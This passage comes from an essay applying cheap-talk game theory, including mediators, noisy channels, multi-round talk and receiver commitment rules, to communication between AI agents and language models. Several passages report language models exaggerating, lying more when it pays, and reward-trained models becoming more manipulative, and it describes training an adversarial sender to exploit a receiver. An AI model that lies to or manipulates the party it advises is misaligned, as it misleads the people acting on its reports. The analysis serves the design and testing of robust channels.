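| GPT-5.2, one chat before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | about 77% | 69% |

GPT-5.2 almost always opened by cooperating, with or without chat, so the difference between the two conditions came from the people. Always defecting was the strategy that best described 40 per cent of them without chat, but almost none with it. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that a single conversation was enough because the model rarely defected first, so later conversations had little to repair.

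People kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. Their most common strategy seemed to be tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) with another person and unconditional cooperation with GPT-5.2, but so few partners defected that the two strategies can barely be distinguished in the data. If many of these people did cooperate unconditionally with GPT-5.2, a model that promised to cooperate and then defected could exploit them.

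Anwar and Georgalos ran two conditions in Lancaster, both of which combined GPT-5.2 with chat, and the other two in Birmingham. A change of laboratory is unlikely to explain a 35-point rise in cooperation. The 8-point advantage of GPT-5.2 over a human partner is less certain, because people also had 120 seconds to chat with the model but only 40 with each other. This advantage was no longer statistically significant in the last three games of each session.

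## What the findings mean for channels designed from equilibrium

Whoever sets up a channel between two agents can choose how many rounds of messages to allow, whether the messages pass through a third party, and even how reliable the line is. Using equilibrium-based design, economists have computed how rational parties would act under different rules and identified which rules would help them share more information. These findings apply to artificial agents only if the agents behave enough like those rational parties.

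To compare the designs at a single bias, suppose the heat-pump adviser has b = 0.2. The partition formula then allows two intervals, [0, 0.1] and [0.1, 1]. The buyer orders 0.05 or 0.55 and loses (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12 = 0.0608 on average, compared with 0.0833 under babbling.

### A mediator that is sometimes wrong on purpose

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, added a neutral mediator to this game. The adviser privately reports the state to the mediator, who recommends an action that the buyer can ignore. A mediator that only passes reports on or groups them into "small" and "large" doesn't help, because the adviser could do the same alone. The mediator helps only if it picks some recommendations at random. The adviser can't credibly do that, since it would always send whichever message it preferred.

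At b = 0.2, the best rule works like this:

- If the adviser reports a state below 0.2, the mediator recommends 0.2.
- If the report is above 0.2, the mediator recommends 0.6 fifteen times out of sixteen, and 0.2 the other time.

The buyer does best by following the recommendation, because each recommendation equals the average state when it is sent. A recommendation of 0.6 is sent only when the state is above 0.2, and those states average 0.6. A recommendation of 0.2 comes from a small house four times in five, and the average state is then 0.1. Otherwise it comes from a larger house, and the average state is 0.6. The overall average for this recommendation is therefore 0.2.

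The adviser no longer gains by exaggerating. If the mediator never erred, dividing the states at 0.2 would lead to orders of 0.1 and 0.6. An adviser that saw 0.2 would want an order of 0.4 and would claim a larger state, because 0.6 is closer to that than 0.1. The deliberate errors make a low recommendation a weaker sign of a small house, so the buyer's lower order rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The 0.4 that the adviser wants at the boundary is now equally far from both orders, and an adviser that sees a smaller state prefers the lower one.

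With the states divided at 0.2, the buyer would lose 0.0433 if every recommendation were right. The deliberate errors add 0.01, which brings the loss to 0.0533. Goltsman and colleagues proved that no mediator can bring the loss below b(1 − b)/3, which is also 0.0533 here. This loss is about 12 per cent lower than in the best partition equilibrium. At b = 0.12, the highest bias in the language-model experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, the best mediator would reduce the loss by less than 0.0001. Mediation matters more at biases between 0.25 and 0.5, where a single direct message conveys nothing in equilibrium but a mediated one still can.

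### Noise on the line

An unreliable channel can replace the mediator. In an example from the economist Roger Myerson, a sender releases a carrier pigeon in only one of two states, and the pigeon gets lost half the time. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether the sender kept it or it got lost. The sender can therefore reveal one state some of the time without always revealing the other.

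*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) applied this idea to the Crawford–Sobel game. With probability ε, the channel replaces the sender's message with a random one, and the receiver can't tell when this has happened. At b = 0.2 the best ε is 1/16, and the outcome matches the best mediator's. This outcome requires senders who see a state above 0.2 to all send the same message, and those who see a lower state to pick at random from all the others. A random replacement is then almost always one of the messages used for low states, so the message for high states stays reliable.

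Now suppose the adviser simply reports the state. Without noise, a buyer who believes the report loses nothing. With noise, the best reply to a message m is (1 − ε)m + ε/2, which is pulled towards the middle, and the loss is

1/12 − (1 − ε)²/12 = ε(2 − ε)/12

At ε = 1/16 this is 0.0101. The noise that would save a rational pair 0.0075 costs an honest pair more than that.

The mediator does even more harm. An honest adviser reports exactly what the mediator's rule requires, but the mediator discards most of that information, which raises the buyer's loss from 0 to 0.0533. A buyer who can tell honest advisers from strategic ones and adjusts to each benefits from the mediator only if more than 88 per cent of advisers are strategic.

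The buyer does even worse with an adviser who reports ω + 0.2, as the language models in the Crawford–Sobel experiment would if they behaved the same way here. Every such report is above 0.2, so the mediator recommends 0.6 fifteen times out of sixteen, whatever the state. A buyer who follows the recommendations loses 0.0983, more than under babbling.

### Talking for longer

Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, showed that the parties can often improve on a single message by holding a meeting before the sender's final report. They use the meeting to generate a random outcome together. For example, each party names a number from 1 to 9 at the same moment, and the remainder when they divide the total by 9 determines whether the conversation continues. Neither can influence the result if the other chooses at random.

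At b = 0.1, the construction works as follows:

1. The adviser says whether the state is above or below 0.2. If it is below, the buyer orders 0.1.
2. If it is above, the parties draw their lottery. With probability 4/9 the talk stops and the buyer orders 0.6.
3. Otherwise the adviser says whether the state is above or below 0.4, and the buyer orders 0.7 or 0.3.

An adviser that sees 0.2 wants an order of 0.3. Saying "below" leads to an order of 0.1 and a loss of 0.04. Saying "above" leads to 0.3 and no loss if the talk continues, but to 0.6 and a loss of 0.09 if it stops. The talk stops with probability 4/9, so the average loss is also 4/9 × 0.09 = 0.04. The risk of a much larger order than it wants keeps an adviser with a slightly smaller house from exaggerating. The buyer's average loss is 0.0300, compared with 0.0308 in the best partition equilibrium, and no mediator could make it lower.

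Goltsman and colleagues proved that a conversation of fixed length can match the best mediator only when the bias b is at most 1/8, or so large that neither helps. At b = 0.2, a two-round equilibrium still beats the partition. The adviser first says whether the state lies between about 0.14 and 0.97 or outside that range. If it lies outside, a lottery ends the conversation 41 per cent of the time, and otherwise the adviser says whether it is below 0.14 or above 0.97. Solving the equilibrium conditions gives the buyer a loss of about 0.057.

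*Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) found that at biases between 1/8 and about 0.35, each extra round improves the best equilibrium in the family studied. This fits the more general result in *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) that long conversations can achieve more than a single message. But Chen and colleagues also remark that most economists regard such constructions as "admirable, but knife-edge". Two agents would be very unlikely to find the code for b = 0.2 unless somebody gave it to them.

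### What the designs take for granted

These calculations rest on four assumptions, and the experiments on artificial agents bear on all of them.

| Assumption | Finding that supports it | Finding that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Each party gives its best reply | Pairs of Q-learners ended very close to their best replies | Language models sent nearly the same number, ω + b, whatever goal the prompt stressed |
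| Each party has correct beliefs | Q-learning receivers learned from rewards what messages meant | Language models followed malicious advice that they rated as bad when asked |
| The parties find the intended equilibrium | Q-learners usually reached the best or second-best partition | Pairs of robot arms with a shared goal barely used their channel, although a good code existed |
| Behaviour settles | Two Q-learners settled as their exploration faded | A lone Q-learning sender with a fully adaptive receiver kept cycling |

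All the supporting findings come from agents that learned small tables of estimates over up to ten million rounds of one game. The designs therefore look more promising for these agents than for prompted language models. None of the experiments on artificial agents described so far included a mediator or deliberate noise, so the closest direct test used people.

In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) told a sender which of two equally likely states, s or t, had occurred. The receiver chose L, C or R. The table gives both players' payoffs for each choice.

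| Receiver's choice | Sender, in state s | Receiver, in state s | Sender, in state t | Receiver, in state t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 110 | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 120 |
| R | 60 | 100 | 130 | 90 |

With direct messages, a sender in state t would always imitate one in state s, so in equilibrium the receiver learns nothing and chooses R, and both earn 95 on average. In the mediated game, a computer passed on the message "t" unchanged but turned "s" into "t" half the time. A sender in state t now does best by reporting it truthfully, because a receiver who sees "t" can't be sure of the state and still chooses R, which pays that sender 130. In this equilibrium, the sender's average payoff rises to 107.5 and the receiver's to 100.

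The most common behaviour moved towards these predictions, and mediation raised payoffs moderately. But many senders kept sending the same message in both states, which is still an equilibrium with the mediator. Receivers also treated messages as more informative than they were. Even with the mediator, they earned less than the 95 they could have expected by always choosing R.

The researchers deliberately used a suboptimal mediator. The payoffs imply that the optimal one would pass on "s" 70 per cent of the time, leaving the receiver indifferent between C and R after seeing "t". They chose 50 per cent to make the right choice clearer, which lowers the receiver's equilibrium payoff by 2 points. That seems a sensible trade for artificial agents too, because an optimal rule often leaves someone exactly indifferent, and a small mistake can then undo it. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella,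 Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) reports this kind of fragility in another mediated game, where subjects' deviations reduced their own payoffs only slightly but led to significantly more conflict.

Adding a mediator or noise doesn't solve the problem of choosing among equilibria, since babbling remains an equilibrium in both cases. According to *Noisy talk*, noise can even replace a single two-interval equilibrium with a continuum of them, depending on how many messages each group of senders uses. Garrido-Merchán points to two further obstacles for learners. No procedure in which each agent adjusts without knowing the other's payoffs can guarantee convergence to equilibrium in every game. And independent learners that keep experimenting tend to select the equilibrium that is safer when a partner is unpredictable, even if another gives both of them a higher payoff.

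### When nobody can compute the benchmark

The uniform-quadratic game is unusual in having a formula for its equilibria. Babichenko and colleagues showed that with many states and many actions, approximating the sender's best cheap-talk equilibrium to within a certain margin is NP-hard. Approximating the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is also NP-hard. A designer may therefore have no practical way to find out what a channel could achieve between rational parties.

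The difficulty comes from two features of cheap talk acting together. The sender must use only messages that are best for it in the current state. It also can't move the receiver to a new belief by inventing a message, because the receiver may interpret an unfamiliar message in any way. Babichenko and colleagues note that linear programming, a fast, standard method, could handle either feature alone.

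When the sender can commit to a signalling rule, designing the channel becomes a linear programme. Designing a mediator is also a linear programme if the states and actions are finite, because the conditions for the sender to report truthfully and the receiver to follow the recommendations are linear in the recommendation probabilities. A mediator can therefore make a channel easier to analyse even where it improves the outcome very little.

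These results concern the hardest cases. Channels with few states, or with a receiver who only has to say yes or no, are still manageable. But the results weaken the hope that agents will find a good equilibrium in a large game just because one exists. If no fast algorithm can find one in general, a fast training procedure can't reliably find one either.

### The case for keeping equilibrium as a guide

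Equilibrium analysis still helps measure how much a channel's performance depends on the sender's habits. Goltsman and colleagues' lower bound on the receiver's loss applies to every equilibrium of every conversation, because a mediator could reproduce the outcome. At b = 0.12 the bound is 0.0352, whereas the language models' messages left a calibrated receiver with a loss of only about 0.002. Nearly all of that difference could disappear if the models began to respond to the payoffs as the theory assumes.

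Models trained on commissions might well start to exaggerate. Most of the models in the Matching Pennies experiment lied more when lying could benefit them. Reinforcement learning made a small model more persuasive when its reward depended on moving the receiver, and the simulated professors trained only on their own reward ended up writing letters that nobody acted on. These results suggest that a model's honesty before training on commissions is weak evidence that it will be honest afterwards. They don't show that a current model will start to exaggerate in the Crawford–Sobel game, where it loses little by being honest with a calibrated receiver.

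Some kinds of agents can exceed the bound, though. The cycling sender in *The Algorithmic Advantage* and its receiver both did better than in any partition equilibrium, as long as the receiver kept up with the sender. Stronger agents may also be better at finding the elaborate codes that make long conversations work, and could therefore gain from designs that are useless to weaker ones.

### The case for designing from behaviour

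The alternative is to observe how senders behave and fit the receiver to that behavior. If every sender reports ω + 0.2, a receiver that subtracts 0.2 recovers ω exactly. This approach doesn't require a mediator or computing an equilibrium.

The weakness appears when somebody replaces the model behind the sender. If the new model reports the state exactly, the receiver orders 0.2 too little and loses 0.04. If it has learned to report ω + 0.4, the receiver places the sender's preferred order and again loses 0.04. Both losses are smaller than the 0.0533 loss with the best mediator. At any bias below 0.25, the receiver loses less when the sender gets its preferred action than in the best mediated equilibrium. The usual reason for distrusting a biased adviser is therefore worth reconsidering when the bias is moderate and known.

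A change in the sender's message format is more dangerous for the receiver than a change in the sender's bias. A deployed receiver built like the first decoder by Hasani Balyani and colleagues would have misread messages and acted on them as soon as GPT-5.5 began to mix interval labels with plain numbers. Refitting the decoder solves the problem only if the receiver eventually learns the true state, as a buyer does when a pump turns out to be too large, and if the sender doesn't change again before there are enough cases to refit on.

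### Rules that the receiver sets

A receiver that runs on published code can commit to a rule much more easily than a sender whose motives were formed in training. Goltsman and colleagues worked out the best rule for a receiver to commit to in the uniform-quadratic game. The receiver follows any recommendation up to a cap of 1 − b, and chooses the cap if the sender asks for more.

At b = 0.2 the cap is 0.8. A sender who sees 0.4 asks for 0.6 and gets it. A sender who sees 0.9 wants 1.1 but has to accept 0.8. Asking for its preferred action is always the sender's best choice, so it only needs to trust that the receiver will follow the rule. The table compares the receiver's loss under this rule with the others at b = 0.2. In the first two rows the receiver knows how the sender behaves, and in the last two it follows the recommendation or the rule however the sender behaves.

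| Channel | Strategic sender | Reports ω | Reports ω + 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | 0.0608 | 0 | 0 |
| Random replacement, 1 in 16 | 0.0533 | 0.0101 | 0.0082 |
| Best mediator | 0.0533 | 0.0533 | 0.0983 |
| Any recommendation up to 0.8 | 0.0293 | 0.0027 | 0.0293 |

The strategic column assumes the best equilibrium that each channel allows. The cap cuts the strategic loss by about half and does reasonably well with both kinds of habitual sender. It also suits language models that name the action that maximises their payoff formula.

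To set the cap, the receiver has to know the sender's bias. If the true bias were 0.4, a cap of 0.8 would give a loss of 0.088, and the receiver would do better to ignore the sender. The receiver must also keep its promise. On hearing 0.6, it can infer that the state is 0.4 and has an incentive to order 0.4 instead. Code can prevent this, but an instruction in a language model's prompt may not.

Changing what the sender is asked can help even if the sender commits to nothing in advance. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods and wants to sell either one. If the seller says only which good is better, the buyer can believe the claim, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This depends on the seller not preferring to sell one good over the other. In Pham's restaurant experiment, the consultant earned a commission on only one restaurant, so asking which was better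 would not have removed the conflict of interest.

### Asking more than one sender

A receiver with two advisers who both know the state can compare their reports. In the simplest scheme Wolitzky describes, the receiver acts on the report if the two agree, and takes an action that both advisers dislike if they don't. An adviser who expects the other to be honest then has nothing to gain by lying. Honest mistakes would also trigger the punishment. However, *Robust Almost Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multi-Sender Cheap Talk* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) proves that equilibria close to full revelation can survive small errors in what the advisers observe, if the range of possible states is large enough.

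Collusion is harder to deal with, and *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) treats it as a common concern whenever a protocol consults several senders. Language models could make the comparison fail without colluding. Two copies of a model that always reports ω + 0.2 would agree every time, so the receiver would accept the wrong number. Using models from different developers might not help, since nearly all the models in the Crawford–Sobel experiment reported this way.

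In *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026), each sender knows something different, and the receiver announces in advance how it will act on what it learns. Suppose two sellers each have a good product with probability 0.3, independently, and each wants to make the sale. The buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one. If the buyer picks the more promising seller, provided its product is at least 50 per cent likely to be good, sellers have a reason to use the prosecutor's trick. When the other seller is honest, an honest seller makes the sale 25.5 per cent of the time, while a seller who vouches for its good products and three in seven of its bad ones makes it 42 per cent of the time.

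If the buyer instead commits to buying only when it is certain of the quality, the trick earns nothing and honesty is the best reply. The buyer then gets a good product whenever at least one seller has one. Teja and colleagues proved that the receiver can find a policy with these properties whatever the probabilities, even if the two qualities are correlated. The only drawback is that the buyer must threaten to turn down offers that are probably good, but it never has to carry out the threat if the sellers respond as predicted.

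The result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that each seller can publicly commit to a signalling rule, a power that the language models in these experiments mostly lacked. This commitment lets the buyer tell a product that is certain to be high quality from one that is only likely to be. If the sellers could say anything, both would always claim high quality, and the buyer's policy would have no information to use. In practice, then, the scheme needs some check on the claims, such as an inspection or a warranty. The MixTalk results suggest that such checks are worthwhile, since Grok invented far less when a reliable check could expose it.

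### Testing against senders that differ

A builder can avoid relying on one theory of the sender by testing the design on many kinds of sender. Tests of the capped rule could include honest senders, senders that add the bias and senders that always ask for the maximum. With the last kind, the receiver's loss would be 0.173, about twice the babbling loss, which is a reason to lower the cap or add a rule for ignoring senders whose messages never vary.

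Testing with varied partners matters because results from one pairing can transfer poorly to another, as they did for the drone and ground-vehicle agents and for DeepSeek-R1's attempts to persuade different receivers. Training with varied partners can also help, as it did for the senders that practised against a mixture of judges.

The most useful member of the test group is probably a sender trained against the finished receiver, with the receiver held fixed. This gives an estimate of how much a sender could gain by exploiting the receiver, and how much the receiver would lose, without assuming that the two will reach an equilibrium. Against a receiver that subtracts 0.2, for instance, the sender should learn to report ω + 0.4. The sender can miss an exploit if its training stalls, as training did for many of the learners above, so a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one.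 Which lie benefits the sender depends on the receiver's rule, so the test has to be repeated after any change to the receiver, as well as when a new sender model is introduced.
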